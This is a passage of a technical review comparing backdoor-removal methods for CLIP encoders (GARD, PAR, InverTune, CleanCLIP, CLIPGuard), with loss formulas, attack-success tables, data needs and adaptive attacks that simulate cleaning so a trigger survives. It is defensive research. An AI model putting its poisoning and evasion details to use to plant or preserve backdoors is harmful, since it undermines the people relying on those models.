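For each clean image, GARD looks for a faint change to the whole picture, with no pixel moving by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. It also looks for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels to paste in the centre. In both cases it maximises

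$$
1-\cos\big(f(x'),\,f(x)\big)
$$

where $f$ is the image encoder, $x$ is the original and $x'$ is the altered image. Each search takes six steps and needs neither the trigger nor the target class.

Training then undoes the movement. Write $u_j^g$ and $u_j^p$ for the embeddings of the image with the global change and with the patch, and $\bar{u}_j$ for the embedding of the original, which this part of the loss treats as fixed. The loss is

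$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{GARD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\frac{0.8}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(1-u_j^g\cdot\bar{u}_j\right)+\frac{0.8}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(1-u_j^p\cdot\bar{u}_j\right)
$$

GARD closely resembles the image half of CleanCLIP's unimodal loss. Both pull an altered image and its original together and rely on the multimodal loss to keep images matched with captions. The main difference is that GARD searches for the alterations, while CleanCLIP draws them at random with AutoAugment.

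GARD also uses no negatives, so it keeps pulling an example and its copy together even when the copy is already the best match. In the earlier example of a dog photograph with a similarity of 0.8 to its own copy, the image half of CleanCLIP's unimodal loss was almost zero at a temperature of 0.01. GARD's term would be 0.2, and would reach zero only when the two embeddings coincide.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the search exposes the backdoor. On a BadVision model, the global change raised the average probability of the target class by 30.6 percentage points, while the patch barely changed it. On a BadCLIP model, the patch raised it by 3.4 points and the global change by 0.1. In each case, the more effective of the two raised the probability of the target class more than that of any other ImageNet class, although the search was not aimed at any particular class. The patch worked even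 though it was in the centre of the image and the real BadCLIP trigger was in a corner.

### How PAR, InverTune and GARD compare

Wang and colleagues ran the three methods on six attacks and two encoders. The table gives the remaining ASR in percent.

| Attack | PAR, ViT-B/32 | InverTune, ViT-B/32 | GARD, ViT-B/32 | PAR, ResNet-50 | InverTune, ResNet-50 | GARD, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
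| BadNet | 41.16 | 6.10 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 5.61 | 0.11 |
| Blended | 0.08 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| SIG | 43.16 | 9.91 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 4.86 | 0.45 |
| BadEncoder | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| BadCLIP | 19.59 | 4.70 | 0.82 | 2.50 | 6.06 | 0.03 |
| BadVision | 11.81 | 55.70 | 0.63 | 2.10 | 33.45 | 0.05 |

GARD stayed below 1% in all 12 settings, whereas CleanCLIP had averaged 23% on ViT-B/32 and 12% on ResNet-50.

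PAR had low ASRs on ResNet-50, but its clean accuracy was only 49% to 50%, about two to four points below CleanCLIP's. The test also used a lower learning rate than PAR's own, which Sun and colleagues had introduced because they couldn't reproduce the published results on 500,000 pairs. With the same lower rate, they found ASRs of 22.94% for SIG and 17.78% for BadCLIP on ResNet-50, far above the figures in the table. PAR evidently needs tuning for each model, which is difficult when the trigger is unknown.

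The methods also used different clean data. PAR used 500,000 CC3M pairs, InverTune 50,000 ImageNet images and GARD 20,000. When Wang and colleagues gave all three the same 20,000 images on ViT-B/32, PAR left ASRs of 98% for BadNet and nearly 100% for BadCLIP. InverTune kept ASRs below 10% for every attack except BadVision. PAR is therefore a bad choice when the only clean data is a small collection of labelled images.

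GARD's clean accuracy on ViT-B/32 was between 57.6% and 61.7%, compared with about 55% after CleanCLIP, though cleaning with ImageNet images probably explains part of this advantage. In retrieval, where GARD used 20,000 CC3M pairs, its clean accuracy was lower than CleanCLIP's for all six attacks, by up to 5.7 points. Its retrieval ASR was above 1% for SIG (2.56%) and BadCLIP (1.88%).

### What GARD needs, and how it might fail

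GARD seems to need about 20,000 clean images. With 10,000, the ASR on ViT-B/32 was 2.10% for BadCLIP but 15.91% for BadVision. With 1,000, it rose to 14.62% for BadCLIP and 87.59% for BadVision. If the number of epochs stayed the same, the smaller sets also meant fewer updates, so training longer on them might lower the ASR somewhat.

Those images have to be very clean. When Wang and colleagues added one triggered image with the attacker's label, the ASR for BadCLIP rose from 0.82% to 19.03%. Two such images raised it to 68.68%, and clean accuracy did not reveal the problem. Checking 20,000 images by hand is at least feasible. The set doesn't have to include the target class, since the ASR was still only 0.03% after all photographs of mushrooms, the target class, were removed.

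Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who know the method, in two ways:

- Every five training steps, the attacker copies the model, applies two GARD updates to the copy, and adjusts the original so that the trigger would still work afterwards.
- The attacker adds GARD's own alignment losses to the attack, so that the search finds less to correct.

When each strategy was applied to BadCLIP and BadVision, the attack success rate was at least 97% before cleaning and at most 0.76% afterwards. This is encouraging, but the attacker simulated only two cleaning updates at a time, while the real cleaning takes about 3,100. An attacker with more computing power could simulate much longer runs.

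On one RTX 4090 graphics card, GARD took 42.5 minutes, InverTune 93, PAR 148 and CleanCLIP 215. GARD was fastest because it used a small dataset. Its searches made it about five times slower per image than CleanCLIP.

### When the weights are out of reach

Users who can only query a model have to clean the input images instead. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* proposes CLIPGuard to do this. CLIPGuard covers one part of an image at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. It then cuts out the most suspicious regions and fills them in with an image-generation model. With the recommended grid, this takes about one second per ImageNet photograph.

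The paper reports ASRs of 2% to 6% on ImageNet images, but these need independent confirmation. Several of its comparison figures for CleanCLIP and PAR match Singh and colleagues' ResNet-50 results under different trigger names, although the paper reports using ViT-B/16. A low ASR for Blended is also surprising, because filling in a few regions should leave most of a whole-image trigger in place.

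### Which method to try

Most defenders don't know the trigger, so they usually choose a method based on their clean data and type of encoder. They still need to run the planted-trigger test, because every result below depends on a particular set of attacks.

| Situation | Method to try | Result to expect | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet-50 pretrained with the multimodal loss alone, 100,000 clean pairs | CleanCLIP | ASR of 0.1% to 11% for standard triggers | Bansal and colleagues; Verma and colleagues |
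| CleanCLIP already in use on a ResNet, but a BadCLIP-type patch survives | CleanerCLIP | ASR of about 20% | Xun and colleagues; Sun and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, at least 250,000 clean pairs, unknown trigger | PAR | Often below 10%, but 42.4% for a striped patch | Singh and colleagues; Sun and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 or ViT-B/32, 20,000 to 50,000 clean images, suspected patch | InverTune | ASR below 10% | Sun and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
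| ResNet-50 or ViT-B/32, 20,000 carefully checked images, unknown or optimised whole-image trigger | GARD | ASR below 1% in classification | Its designers only |
| No trustworthy real pairs | PAR with synthetic pairs | ASR of 4% to 16% for two structured triggers, with lower ImageNet accuracy | Its designers only |
| Fixed list of classes, 50,000 labelled images, no need for captions | Supervised fine-tuning | ASR near 0% for standard triggers | Bansal and colleagues only |
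| No access to the weights | CLIPGuard | Reported ASR of 2% to 6% | Its designers only |
| Model pretrained with a unimodal loss | No proven choice; retrain on filtered data if possible | CleanCLIP loses much of the accuracy | Verma and colleagues, for CleanCLIP |
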